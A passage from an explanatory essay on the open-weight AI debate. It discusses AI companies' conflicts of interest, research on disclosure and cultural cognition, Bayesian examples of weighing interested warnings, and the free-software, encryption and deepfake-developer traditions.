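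Business interests also affect how companies that sell open models respond to warnings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report on AI companies' safety practices, whose approach Mistral said penalized open-source developers. Mistral argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that having a few companies decide for everyone in private was also a risk. It had a commercial reason to object whether or not the assessment was fair, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

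Some AI employees have asked for something that might cost their employers money. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, published a petition asking the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Most signatories probably hold shares or options in their companies, so slower progress could make them poorer. The petition concerned the automation of AI research, not open weights, but it makes it harder to believe that fear of AI is only a sales technique.

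### Distrust from people who fear AI

Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger. By the autumn, many people who thought the danger was very great had also stopped trusting the company, for the opposite reason.

In October, *Politico* published a draft of a federal AI bill Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, explains in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal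 language for a few congressional offices, and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter, was not satisfied. Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI systems that improve themselves "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center based this conclusion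 partly on Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signatories disagree about most things. They include the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Stephen Casper, who studies the risks of open-weight models, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said they were united by alarm at a company that believes the world is better off if it dominates.

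Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that other companies would compete on safety.

The statement doesn't mention open weights, and several people who signed it are worried about open-weight models too. They agree that advanced AI is dangerous but doubt that Anthropic behaves as if it believed its own warnings. The statement may still affect an engineer who is unsure about open weights much as a denial of the danger would, because some of the people who could have vouched for Anthropic have publicly questioned its honesty.

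Sacks says Anthropic wants rules so strict that nobody else can follow them, and Hashim says it proposed rules that were too weak. These accusations could both be true if the company wants light rules for itself and heavy ones for others. Testing that would require comparing what the draft bill would cost Anthropic with what it would cost an open-weight developer.

Anthropic also doesn't always benefit from alarm, because it loses when people fear its own models, even though it gains when they fear other companies' models. People who suspect the company of self-interest should be more skeptical when it warns about a competitor or reassures them about itself, as it did in June over Fable 5. They have less reason to doubt it when it reports problems with its own models.

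### How people treat interested sources

Researchers have tested a parallel case in medicine by experiment. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a study with general practitioners, summarizes why doctors might be wary. Industry-funded trials reach positive conclusions more often than others, and documents disclosed in lawsuits show that companies have selectively reported favorable results.

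In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, for example how many patients it had and how long it followed them. They also varied the funding disclosure, so that some summaries named a drug company, some named the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, and some named no funder.

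The doctors trusted the more rigorous trials more. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in its result and were less willing to prescribe the drug. According to Medical Xpress (2012), this effect was about the same for good and bad studies.

The researchers thought the quality of a trial should count for more than its funding, as Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported, but NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended the doctors. A large randomized trial leaves the funder fewer ways to distort the result than a small, short one does, so it is hard to justify discounting both equally. But some discount makes sense even for the best trial, because readers can't see which trials the company never published. The doctors also knew that the drugs were invented and that the study was about funding, which may have made them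 more suspicious than usual. The study with general practitioners found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

In another experiment, people were too trusting. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had participants guess the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Each got a suggested value from an adviser with better information about the jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the second group had to disclose this.

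The advisers who disclosed their interest exaggerated more than those who kept it secret. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so they ended up with less money than guessers whose advisers had disclosed nothing. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected people to discount their advice, and partly because they felt people who had been warned had no right to complain. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a similar result with guesses about house prices in Pittsburgh.

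People can also follow advice that they distrust. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended the worse of two gambles because they would profit if the person they advised chose it. When advisers disclosed this interest, 81 percent of people followed the advice, compared with 52 percent without disclosure, even though they trusted it less. They apparently complied because refusing would have felt like accusing the adviser of corruption. People were less likely to follow the advice when they chose in private, so this pressure is probably weaker for programmers reading a company's blog.

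If a company expects the public to discount its warnings, it may be tempted to exaggerate them, which would give its critics a better reason to discount the next one. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, caution that laboratory experiments disagree about whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps. They say the experiments that find it helpful often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

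A commercial interest can distort advice even when the adviser is sincere. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation, which includes the coin-jar study, reviews research suggesting that bias from conflicts of interest is more often unconscious than deliberate. Amodei and Huang may both believe everything they say about open weights, but their sincerity wouldn't show that either is right.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that hearing from a second adviser with no conflict of interest helped people give a conflicted adviser's advice less weight. This worked only if both advisers' interests were clear, the conflicted advice was obviously biased and the two pieces of advice arrived together.

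### How much should an interested warning count?

To see how much a warning from a source with a commercial interest should change someone's mind, suppose a developer believes that 20 percent of new open-weight releases of a certain kind are dangerous. Out of 1,000 such releases, 200 would be dangerous and 800 would not.

Suppose a neutral evaluator warns about 80 percent of 200 dangerous releases and mistakenly about 10 percent of 800 harmless ones. That makes 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so the chance that a release is dangerous if the evaluator warns about it is 160 out of 240, or about 67 percent.

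Suppose the warning comes from a company that sells a competing closed model. The company warns about 95 percent of the dangerous releases, because it watches its competitors closely, but also about 60 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 190 correct warnings and 480 false alarms, so a release it warns about has only about a 28 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 20 percent without the warning.

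| What the developer hears | Dangerous releases | Harmless releases | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The neutral evaluator warns | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| The company warns | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| The company warns, and the evaluator confirms it | 152 | 48 | 76% |
| The company warns, but the evaluator finds no danger | 38 | 432 | 8% |
| The company does not warn | 10 | 320 | 3% |

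So the developer is right to discount the company's warning heavily but wrong to reject it outright, because 28 percent is still more than 20. Ignoring the warning would be correct only if the company warned equally often about harmless and dangerous releases. Treating it as evidence of safety would make sense only if the company warned more often about harmless releases, which hardly anyone believes.

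As the last row shows, when a company that is quick to warn about its competitors gives no warning, that is strong evidence of safety. If Anthropic examined a competitor's open-weight model and called it harmless, that would be stronger evidence of safety than the same statement from a neutral evaluator. With no warning from the neutral evaluator, the chance of danger would be about 5 percent.

The percentages are invented, and the most important one is the company's false-alarm rate. If it were 20 percent instead of 60, the warning would raise the chance of danger to 54 percent, and if it were 95 percent, the warning would leave that chance unchanged. Sacks and Amodei could agree on every other number and still reach very different conclusions because of this one. A long record of warnings would settle what the rate is, but there are only a few so far, and people still argue about whether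 the first, over GPT-2, was a false alarm.

How much to discount a company's claim also depends on the kind of claim. A company risks embarrassment if it publishes a wrong test score that others can check within weeks. It risks much less by predicting that open weights will help attackers more than defenders, since years may pass before anyone knows. A reader could reasonably give the score close to full weight and the prediction very little, rather than discounting everything the company says equally, as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did with drug trials.

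The same reasoning applies to the July letter. A cloud company that earns money from open models would probably say that they help defenders whether or not they do, so its signature adds little evidence. More than 270 signatures from companies with similar interests are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements would be.

A warning from a company with a commercial interest regains most of its lost credibility when an outside evaluator confirms it. In the table, confirmation raises the estimated chance of danger from 28 to 76 percent, slightly above the estimate from the neutral evaluator's warning alone. This assumes that the evaluator ran its own tests. If it only repeated the company's figures, the estimate should stay at 28 percent.

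A reader who gave almost no weight to Anthropic's September findings on GLM-5.3 could still rely on CAISI's earlier assessment of the model's hacking ability. Nobody has yet done a comparable check of Amodei's other prediction, that biology will favor attackers.

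## Why does more knowledge not bring agreement?

Research on cultural cognition, the tendency to judge facts about risk in ways that fit the values of one's own group, suggests that knowledge can sometimes widen a disagreement. People who disagree about a danger often assume that the other side doesn't understand it, but if they were right, disagreement would shrink as people learned more, and engineers who know AI models well would largely agree about releasing them. The cultural cognition studies mostly tested ordinary Americans, however, and other researchers have struggled to reproduce one of the best-known results.

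### Values and standing

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that every society chooses which dangers to worry about, and that the choice helps defend a way of life. Someone who blames big companies for inequality has a reason to notice pollution, since it is one more thing to blame them for, while someone who admires industry has a reason to think the pollution is slight.

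Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues turned this idea into two questionnaire scales. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale measures whether people prefer clear social ranks or equality. The individualism-communitarianism scale measures whether they think people should look after themselves or society should look after its members. In American disputes over environmental and technological risks, hierarchical individualists usually see less danger than egalitarian communitarians do. Some public health disputes divide people differently.

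In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain why values might affect beliefs about facts. A single voter's or shopper's belief about climate change makes almost no difference to the climate. But a person who disagrees with everyone at their church or workplace may lose friends, trust and perhaps a job. It can be sensible for each person to believe what their group believes, even though society suffers when everyone does so. The researchers call forming beliefs this way identity-protective cognition.

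Researchers think this kind of disagreement is rare. Americans don't split this way over antibiotics or cell phone radiation. People feel pressure to agree with their group only when a factual claim becomes a sign of which group they belong to.

### Balanced information about a new technology

Polls had shown that the people who knew most about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, were the most likely to think it safe, so many commentators expected the public to warm to it over time. The Cultural Cognition Project's 2009 paper *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* describes an experiment in which some of the 1,850 participants read a balanced account of its risks and benefits and the others read none. Those who read the account did not become more positive as a group. Readers with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that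 the benefits outweighed the risks, while those with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to conclude the opposite.

Polls that linked knowledge of nanotechnology with confidence in it had another possible explanation. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that people who are enthusiastic about technology "tend to learn about new technologies before other people do". Their enthusiasm would then explain both their knowledge and their confidence. The same could be true of open-weight models. If a survey showed that programmers who use them every day worry less about them, the programmers might have learned that the danger is small, or they might have started using the models because they already liked them.

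Another experiment, published in 2011, tested whom people regard as experts. It involved 1,500 American adults (Journalist's Resource, *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*), who read about scientists with impressive careers, such as a meteorology professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate from Harvard. Half the participants were told that the scientist considered a risk high, and half that he considered it low. The risks were climate change, nuclear waste disposal and the carrying of concealed handguns. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, reports that people were much more likely to call the scientist an expert when he agreed with the view common in their own group.

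In the HPV vaccine experiment, people judged an argument partly by the apparent values of the person making it, whereas in this study they judged the person by the conclusion. Someone who does this for years will come to believe that nearly all the real experts agree with them. According to Yale Scientific, both cultural groups in the study believed this, and neither group's views matched reports from the National Academy of Sciences more often than the other's. A programmer who says that no serious security researcher believes a warning may have made the same mistake, and so may a safety researcher who says that every serious one does.

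*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) measured how much 1,540 American adults knew about science and how well they reasoned with numbers, then asked them how serious a risk climate change was. The divide between the cultural groups was widest among the best-informed people. If ignorance explained the lack of concern, those people should have been the most worried. Because the study was a survey, it can't show that knowledge caused the divide. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely, and so know better what their side thinks.

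### A skin cream and a gun ban

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults to see how skill might widen a divide. The participants first took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Some then read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and saw a table like this one.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
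| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. People who used the cream did worse. About 75 percent of them improved (223 of 298), compared with about 84 percent of those who didn't use it (107 of 128). The raw counts can wrongly suggest that the cream works, because more of its users improved (223) than got worse (75), and more people improved with it (223) than without it (107). The second comparison ignores the difference in size between the two groups.

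Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime fell or rose. In both versions, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it didn't.

Fifty-nine percent of people got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well, and people with higher numeracy did better. On the gun ban version, higher numeracy helped much more when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point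 difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the real effect might have been quite small.

Kahan and colleagues thought that numerate people accepted the quick, wrong answer when they liked it and did the harder arithmetic when they didn't. If so, they were using their skill to defend their beliefs. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) describes a similar pattern in a study where participants took a short test of how carefully they reason. The researchers told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and told others that skeptics do. Participants thought better of the test when told that their own side scored higher, and the highest scorers showed this tendency most strongly.

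Engineers might do something similar. An engineer who dislikes a report on a model's hacking ability might look for faults in the test, such as the lack of active defenders in a simulated network. If the report had found no danger, the same engineer might have read only the summary. The faults could be real in both cases, but the engineer would find them only in the unwelcome report.

### Attempts to repeat the result

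*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reported a failure to replicate the finding about numeracy, although people did favor answers that suited their politics. Kahan objected that the sample was much smaller and had too little variety in politics and numeracy. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reprints the emails. Ballarini agreed that "replication" had been the wrong word. Sloman stood by the claim, arguing that each participant had solved more problems, which partly made up for the small sample. The blogger sided with Kahan.

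*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) was harder to dismiss than earlier studies because it used a large sample and a plan of analysis registered in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want. The philosophy paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect, while a later replication lists it among those with mixed results.

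That later replication, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), is the most thorough of those described here. Kahan had argued that a fair test needed a representative sample of Americans, so the researchers recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to provide one and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Each participant saw the same numbers as in 2013, in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

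People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But more numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the subject of the original study, politics made a difference of about 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and about 2 points among the rest. This was the reverse of the original pattern, though the contrast could have been chance. Only the results on taxes looked a little like the original, and that could have been chance too.

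Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts: one, in Australia, had found the effect, six had not, and three had mixed results. More recently, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* again found that people favored studies they agreed with, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy made the bias stronger or weaker.

The experiments suggest a modest political bias in how people read evidence, but give little reason to think that skill usually makes it worse. This weakens the explanation that technical communities are divided because their members are clever enough to convince themselves of anything.

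Other critics question how often identity matters. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found little disagreement between American parties on most of the scientific controversies they studied, and people who reasoned better tended to hold views closer to the science. Van der Linden's *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) disputes another prediction, that telling people about a scientific consensus will push them further apart. He says studies have mostly failed to show this, but he too had a stake in the answer, because he was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism.

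### Identity or prior belief

A deeper objection is that the experiments may not separate group loyalty from reasonable doubt. If a kitchen thermometer shows 60 degrees Celsius on a cool day, a sensible person will suspect the thermometer, because the reading conflicts with everything else they know. People may doubt a surprising study for the same reason. A Democrat who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to doubt a table that shows the opposite, apart from any loyalty to other Democrats.

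In 2021, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that people's reliance on their earlier beliefs could explain results like Kahan's. Political identity and earlier beliefs usually go together, so an experiment that records only a person's politics can't separate their effects. If careful reasoners rely more on what they already believe, they will appear more partisan than other people, even if they care no more about their group.

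In the first of his two 2016 essays, Kahan had already argued that experimenters can separate the effects of identity and earlier beliefs by changing how evidence relates to someone's group while leaving that person's earlier beliefs alone. He and his colleagues had done this with climate change. Some participants read about geoengineering, technology that might counter warming without cutting emissions, before they judged the evidence for warming. Compared with participants who had read about stricter emission limits, people who favored free markets found the evidence much stronger, and people who distrusted markets found it weaker. Neither group had learned anything new about whether the planet was warming. Kahan also pointed to nanotechnology, where most participants had no earlier opinion to defend.

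Stagnaro and colleagues tested the two explanations together. After they accounted for participants' earlier beliefs about the policy, political identity still made a difference of 8.1 percentage points, and earlier beliefs added 6.1. Both seem to matter, but their exact shares are less certain. A few questions measure beliefs only roughly, so some of the apparent effect of identity could come from earlier beliefs that the questions missed.

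### Judges, lawyers and other specialists

Specialists might resist this kind of bias better, because their training teaches them how to weigh evidence in their own field. They might also be worse at it, if their careers depend on one of the answers. Kahan discusses both possibilities in his second essay and says the few existing studies of scientists did not settle the matter.

The best evidence for resistance comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. They gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students. Each problem depended on the meaning of an ambiguous law, and the researchers changed details that were legally irrelevant but politically charged. In one problem, an officer might have broken a law on disclosing information by alerting a family-counseling center. When the center supported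 abortion rights, 52 percent of people with egalitarian and individualist values thought the officer had broken the law. When the center opposed abortion, 60 percent did.

Members of the public and law students divided according to their values, while judges and lawyers mostly agreed with one another, whatever their values. But on climate change and the legalization of marijuana, the same judges and lawyers divided much as everyone else did. Professional training seems to have protected their judgment only on the kind of question it covered.

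In 1993, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler asked scientists who had publicly defended or attacked parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, to review an invented experiment. Half of them read that it had found evidence for such abilities, and half that it had found none. They judged its methods largely by whether they agreed with the result. Kahan suggests that training may protect scientists less when their professional status depends on a particular claim, though he notes that ordinary reliance on earlier beliefs could also explain Koehler's finding.

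None of these experiments recruited AI researchers, so the table separates what the experiments tested from what the results might imply for people who argue about open weights.

| Finding | Who took part | What it implies for AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People read evidence in ways that suit their politics | The American public, in several experiments | Inference only |
| Skill with numbers increases this bias | The American public, with conflicting results | Inference only, and a weak one |
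| Training protects judgment within a field | Judges and lawyers | Inference only |
| Committed scientists judge studies by their results | Defenders and critics of parapsychology | Inference only |
| Cultural values help predict attitudes to AI | American adults and technology workers | Partly tested, but not on open weights |

In *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (2023), the study in the last row, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers studying for an online master's degree in computer science. Individualism and egalitarianism helped predict people's views of AI, as did general caution about risk and skepticism about technology. The survey covered particular uses of AI and how to govern them. Like the 2012 climate study, it shows that values and opinions are correlated, which is weaker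 evidence than an experiment would give.

Applying the study of judges to open weights requires deciding which questions belong to which profession. Judging whether an attack written by a model works is within a security specialist's field, so one would expect specialists to agree about it. This fits the response to GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability few people disputed. But estimating how many hospitals criminals will attack because of a release requires knowing about criminals, hospital budgets and insurance as well as models. A machine-learning engineer has little more training for that than a judge has for climate science, and it isn't clear that anyone is an expert in all of these subjects.

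Training can also bring a profession to agree for reasons other than evidence. Kahan raises the possibility that a field converges on views that have become a sign of basic competence. Programmers learn early, for example, that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. This is good advice for most software, and repeating it also shows that someone belongs to the profession. An engineer might apply it to model weights without asking whether the comparison holds, even though a developer can repair flawed software for everyone but can't repair a model that people have already copied.

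Engineers also differ from the public in what they have at stake. Kahan's theory assumes that an ordinary person loses nothing by being wrong. A security chief who underestimates AI hacking may lose a company's data, so they have a strong reason to get the facts right. Stakes also mattered in an experiment by Khanna and Sood, where more numerate participants gave fewer politically biased answers to the gun-control problem when correct answers earned money. Kahan found this result compelling but noted that people aren't normally paid for correct opinions. Many software developers may care more from day to day about the esteem of colleagues who build open models than about a distant attack on somebody else.

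People's values also don't clearly predict which side they would take on open weights. An individualist may like open weights because no company or government can take them away. An egalitarian may like them because they spread power, or dislike them because attackers would hurt people who can't afford good security. The University College London survey found that most researchers favored openness and many worried about crime, not the neat division we would expect if open weights had already become a marker of group identity. Cultural cognition may still explain the views of the most committed people on each side. It would predict that they argue more about forecasts and causes than about values, as the guests on Lex Fridman's podcast did.

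### Two readers of the same warning

Even unbiased people can draw further apart when they see the same evidence. Kahan illustrates this with imaginary people who read a study of whether humans cause global warming and agree that its results are three times as likely if humans do. Daphne, a Democrat, raises her estimate of the probability that humans cause it from 33 percent to 60, so she now believes that they probably do. Rita, a Republican, raises hers from 1 percent to 3. A poll that counted believers would show the parties moving apart, although both women tripled their odds that humans are responsible.

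Kahan also describes a Republican called Ron, who read the study before the experiment began. Ron stays at 9 percent because he had already taken the study into account. Similarly, a programmer who doesn't react to a headline about a model's hacking scores may be stubborn, or may have read the original report a month earlier.

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that reasonable people can move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence if they have different beliefs about how it came about. The paper also reconsiders experiments that psychologists had treated as proof of bias. In a famous one from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups said they had become more confident in their views. In the 2014 paper's own experiment, people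 tended to change their minds in the directions that its mathematical model predicted.

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, both think there is a 50 percent chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous. Then an evaluator issues a warning about it.

Ana thinks evaluators mostly do their job. She expects them to warn about 80 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, about 20 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 models like this one, she expects 50 to be dangerous and 50 harmless. Evaluators would warn about 40 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones. So 40 of the 50 models with warnings would be dangerous, and a warning raises Ana's estimate that this model is dangerous from 50 to 80 percent.

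Ben thinks officials and companies keep quiet about real dangers while they repair the damage, and warn mostly when a competitor gets ahead. He expects warnings about 50 percent of dangerous models and 70 percent of harmless ones. Out of the same 100 models, evaluators would warn about 25 dangerous ones and 35 harmless ones. Since only 25 of those 60 models would be dangerous, a warning lowers Ben's estimate that a model is dangerous from 50 percent to about 42 percent.

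| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a warning if it is harmless | 20% | 70% |
| Estimate of danger before any warning | 50% | 50% |
| After one warning | 80% | 42% |
| After a second, independent warning | 94% | 34% |

Neither person has made an arithmetic mistake, and a second warning moves their views further apart. If an evaluator answered Ben's doubts by repeating the warning more forcefully, Ben would become more confident that the model was harmless.

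Ben's view is extreme, and probably few people hold it about a government institute that publishes its methods. Suppose a third programmer, Cara, thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right about evaluators. She would expect warnings about 65 percent of dangerous models and 45 percent of harmless ones, so a warning would raise her estimate that a model is dangerous to 59 percent.

Cara can also learn which of them is right. If the evaluator warned about the model and it turns out to be dangerous, she should raise the chance that Ana is right from 50 to 62 percent. If the warning turns out to be false, she should lower it from 50 to 22 percent. The false alarm changes her estimate more than the correct warning does, so people without any bias could lose trust faster than they gain it. This result depends on the invented numbers, but it resembles the pattern that Slovic found with his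 nuclear plant.

The calculation does not show whether Ben is being reasonable, because it starts from his view of evaluators. As Kahan points out, Bayes' rule, the formula behind these figures, determines how far a piece of evidence should move someone once they have decided how strong it is, but not how they should decide that. If Ben based his 50 and 70 percent on a record of past warnings, he is following the evidence. If he adopted them because everyone in his favorite forum talks that way, identity may have shaped his judgment before he saw the warning.

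One way to find out would be to ask Ben about a warning he has no reason to dislike, such as a report from the same institute that a closed model from a company he distrusts has weak safeguards. If he still thinks the warning makes danger less likely, he is at least applying the same standard. If he now finds the institute reliable, he would need to explain why its motives changed with the subject. Ana could take the same test with a report that an open-weight model is safe.

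## Do people reject the danger, or the limits proposed with it?

A programmer can trust an evaluator completely, accept that a model is dangerous, and still oppose keeping its weights private. For a bank or a hospital, a limit on release might mean higher prices and less control over its data. Many programmers would see the limit as an attack on a principle their profession has argued about for forty years.

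### Freedom for any purpose

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced that he would write a complete operating system that anyone could copy and change. Companies had begun to keep secret their source code, the text that programmers write and read. Stallman thought this stopped programmers from helping each other. The Free Software Foundation, which he started two years later, defines free software by four freedoms. Users may run a program for any purpose, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on modified versions. The foundation calls the first of these "Freedom 0". Its best-known license, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets people distribute modified versions only if they give others the same rights.

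In 1998 some programmers who wanted businesses to adopt free software began calling it "open source" and founded the Open Source Initiative. They talked less about ethics than Stallman did, but they kept Freedom 0, so a license that limits who may use a program, or for what, does not count as open source.

The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative both oppose license restrictions, even on terrible uses. The Open Source Initiative writes that "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that the Free Software Foundation opposes even a clause against torture, because nobody could enforce it. The foundation also fears that authors would add their own clauses, such as bans on use for meat production or war. A company that combines hundreds of free components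 could never comply with them all, and would buy proprietary software instead.

The anthropologist Christopher Kelty did fieldwork among programmers in Boston, Berlin and Bangalore for *Two Bits* (2008). He called them a "recursive public", a group whose shared concern is the technology that allows it to be a group. Free-software programmers meet on servers that run software they wrote themselves, so they may take a restriction on the software as a restriction on the group.

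Gabriella Coleman studied the volunteers who produce Debian, a free operating system, for *Coding Freedom* (2013). Applicants had to prove their skill and answer questions about licenses and the philosophy of free software. Coleman found that many of these programmers had come to regard code as a form of speech. After film studios sued to stop the spread of DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, the programmer Seth Schoen rewrote its instructions as a long series of haiku, so a judge who banned the program would have to explain why the poem was legal.

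Both books are about committed members, and plenty of people now use open code only because their job requires it. Model weights also don't fit the tradition perfectly, since nobody writes or reads them like source code, and programmers could still meet and work together without them. But a developer who learned Debian's principles at twenty is likely to see a downloadable model as something else people should be free to run.

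### The fight over encryption

Programmers have already fought the American government over publishing something that officials called dangerous. Bedor (2026) retold the story in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, a week after Kimi K3 came out. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages. The government treated strong encryption as military technology that required permission to export, and opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges.

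The rules also applied to SSL, which Netscape had created to protect connections to websites. Netscape could give foreigners only a weak version with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit American version had 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit key in eight days. Bedor points out that many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to get. Courts eventually treated published encryption code as protected speech, and the government relaxed the rules.

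Bedor concludes that governments can hardly suppress open software, and that they handicap their own citizens when they try. This is true of copying, since model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was. Production is easier to control, because one person could write PGP, but few organizations can afford to train a leading model, and a government can find them. However, several of the best publishers of weights are in China, where American rules don't apply.

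Another difference is that encryption mostly protects the person using it, while a model that writes attack code can hurt others directly. Officials in the 1990s warned that encryption would help criminals and terrorists hide. It sometimes did, but online banking and shopping also depend on it. Programmers who remember this have reason to be suspicious of the next such warning, whoever gives it.

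### Makers of deepfake software

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with developers of a free program for making deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on someone else. Few open-source developers have had to think about misuse as much as they have. According to a 2019 study the paper cites, 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown.

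The researchers picked this project because its leaders had publicly opposed such uses. Anyone who even discussed pornographic material in its chat rooms was supposed to lose access immediately. The researchers interviewed eleven people, mostly for about an hour each, including programmers, testers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users. All were men, most lived in the United States or Europe, and they had typically spent two years with the project.

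They did not defend themselves by denying the harm. One leader discussed the likelihood that someone had used the program to try to influence an election. They argued instead that they could do little about it:

- **The license.** The leaders had chosen the GPL themselves, but spoke of it as something that tied their hands. "There are no restrictions on it," one said of free software. A moderator thought that giving up the open license would "kill the project", because volunteers would stop helping.
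- **Filters.** They had discussed a filter that would refuse to process nude images, and a watermark to mark videos as fake. Many saw no point, because anyone could delete a safeguard from open code. Some also thought it wrong to force a restriction onto users' own computers.
- **Forking.** A fork is a separate copy of a project that other people develop in their own way. One leader expected a filter to drive users to a fork with no ethical rules and no moderators.
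- **Inevitability.** The original face-swapping method was already public and other programs used it. If this project closed, its contributors thought, people would simply switch.

One contributor noticed that some deepfake apps could filter nude pictures because they processed users' photos on the company's servers. Developers of closed models have the same advantage over developers of open-weight ones.

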